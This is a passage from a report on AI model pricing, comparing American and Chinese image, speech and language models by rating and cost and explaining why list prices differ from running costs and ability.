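| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1,195 ± 9 | $211 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | 1,148 ± 10 | $39 |
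| Muse Image | Meta | 1,112 ± 10 | $10 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 1,100 ± 8 | $134 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | Alibaba | 1,088 ± 10 | $40 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | 1,079 ± 8 | $90 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | Alibaba | 1,076 ± 10 | $30 |
| Z-Image Turbo | Alibaba | 941 ± 9 | $5 |

Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro costs 70% less than Google's Nano Banana Pro, and the difference between their ratings is within the margin of error. But it costs four times as much as Meta's Muse Image and is rated 24 points lower. Whether the Chinese model looks cheap or expensive therefore depends on which of these American models it is compared with.

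The cheapest image model at the level of the best Chinese ones was American. Muse Image was cheaper than every Chinese model rated above 941, and voters preferred its pictures to all of theirs. Of the two Chinese labs, ByteDance charged three times as much as Alibaba for a model with a nearly identical rating.

The highest-rated pictures cost far more. OpenAI charged more than five times as much as Microsoft for a model that would win about 57% of head-to-head votes against Microsoft's. The higher price could be worth paying for a single advertisement but not for a million product thumbnails. The price per picture also doesn't account for pictures the customer can't use. If a customer can use half the pictures from a model that charges $40 per 1,000 and 90% of those from a model that charges $67 per 1,000, then 1,000 usable pictures cost $80 from the first and $74 from the second.

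### Speech

Speech prices are harder to compare because the units differ. Companies commonly charge for transcription by the minute, for synthetic speech by the character and for conversation by the token or minute. A single model's price can also depend on the type of input. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at $0.25 per million input tokens for text and $0.50 for audio, so a lab's text price doesn't show what it charges for voice.

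The same price per character also buys different amounts of speech in different languages. An hour of English at 150 words a minute is about 50,000 characters, including spaces. An hour of Mandarin at 250 characters a minute is about 15,000. At $20 per million characters, the English hour costs $1.00 and the Mandarin hour $0.30, unless the company counts each Chinese character as more than one. A comparison of American and Chinese voices should therefore use the price of an hour of speech in the same language, for voices that listeners rate about equally.

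A fair price comparison of transcription services includes the cost of correcting mistakes. An hour of English at 150 words a minute has 9,000 words. At the error rates in Artificial Analysis's test, Alibaba's best model would make about 153 mistakes and OpenAI's about 297. If an editor needs five seconds to fix each one, OpenAI's extra 144 mistakes would take 12 minutes, which costs $6 at $30 an hour. A service that charged two cents a minute less would save $1.20 on the same recording. For a searchable archive that nobody corrects, the cheaper service could be the better choice.

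### Why price isn't production cost

A company can change a model's price without any change in the cost of running it. Google's launch discount halved the price of Gemini 4 Argon, so users would pay $3.98 per task instead of $1.99 once it ended. OpenAI is unlikely to have made GPT-5.6 Luna 80% cheaper to run in three weeks. Either the original price included a large margin, or OpenAI accepted a small margin or a loss to keep customers during a price war.

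Moonshot's prices also changed independently of model size. It charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 in July and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, although both have 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot may have used better software to lower the cost of running the model, or it may have accepted less profit. Cost differences between labs are just as hard to explain by size. In July, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per index task and GLM-5.2 cost $0.32, although V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters.

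The cost of generating tokens depends heavily on the chips and how busy they are. In simplified form,

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the servers / millions of tokens generated per hour

A group of chips that costs $20 an hour and generates 5,000 tokens a second for all its users produces 18 million tokens an hour, at $1.11 per million. If it is busy only half the time, the cost doubles to $2.22. A lab with older chips could therefore have a lower cost per token than a lab with better chips if it has many more customers. These figures leave out research, training and staff, which the company has to pay for from its margin or from investors' money. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and could afford to sell Muse Ember at a loss, but its price list doesn't show whether it does.

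Open-weight models give outsiders more evidence about running costs, because any company can rent chips and sell access to the models. These hosts don't have to recover the cost of training, so competition between them should push the price towards the cost of running the model. If several independent hosts can profitably match a Chinese lab's price, the lab probably isn't selling below its running costs. Outsiders can't check a closed model's price this way.

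Hosts don't always serve the same version of a model, though. Some compress it by storing its parameters less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. Artificial Analysis measures each host's accuracy as a percentage of a reference version's. In its July assessment, CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve the same one to its own customers, and checked that the compression hadn't noticeably lowered the scores.

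CAISI's cost figures for V4 Pro are also prices. CAISI ran the model itself on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, then applied DeepSeek's list prices to the number of tokens. The figures therefore show what a customer would pay DeepSeek, not what the work cost CAISI or what it would cost DeepSeek on its own hardware.

### What a low price shows about ability

A lower running cost at equal ability would show that a lab needs less computing power for the same result. That would be a technical achievement, and especially useful to Chinese labs with limited access to advanced chips. A low price alone is weaker evidence of efficiency, because a lab may also charge less when customers see its model as second-best.

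Cheaper models can sometimes make up for lower ability through repeated attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 50% chance of success on each try has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. If each try costs a quarter as much as one from a rival that succeeds 80% of the time, three tries are cheaper than one from the rival and more likely to produce a right answer. But the user needs a reliable way to recognise the right answer, such as a program that checks the code. Repetition also helps much less when a model makes the same mistake every time, and not at all on tasks it can't do.

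A lab's models can be cheap at one level of ability and expensive at a higher one. Meta's Muse Ember was the cheapest model at 36 points in November, but Meta's best model scored 17 points below Gemini 4 Neon and cost more per task. Muse Ember's low price was therefore not evidence that Meta could match Google's best model, and a low price for a small Chinese model is equally poor evidence of how close its maker is to the frontier.
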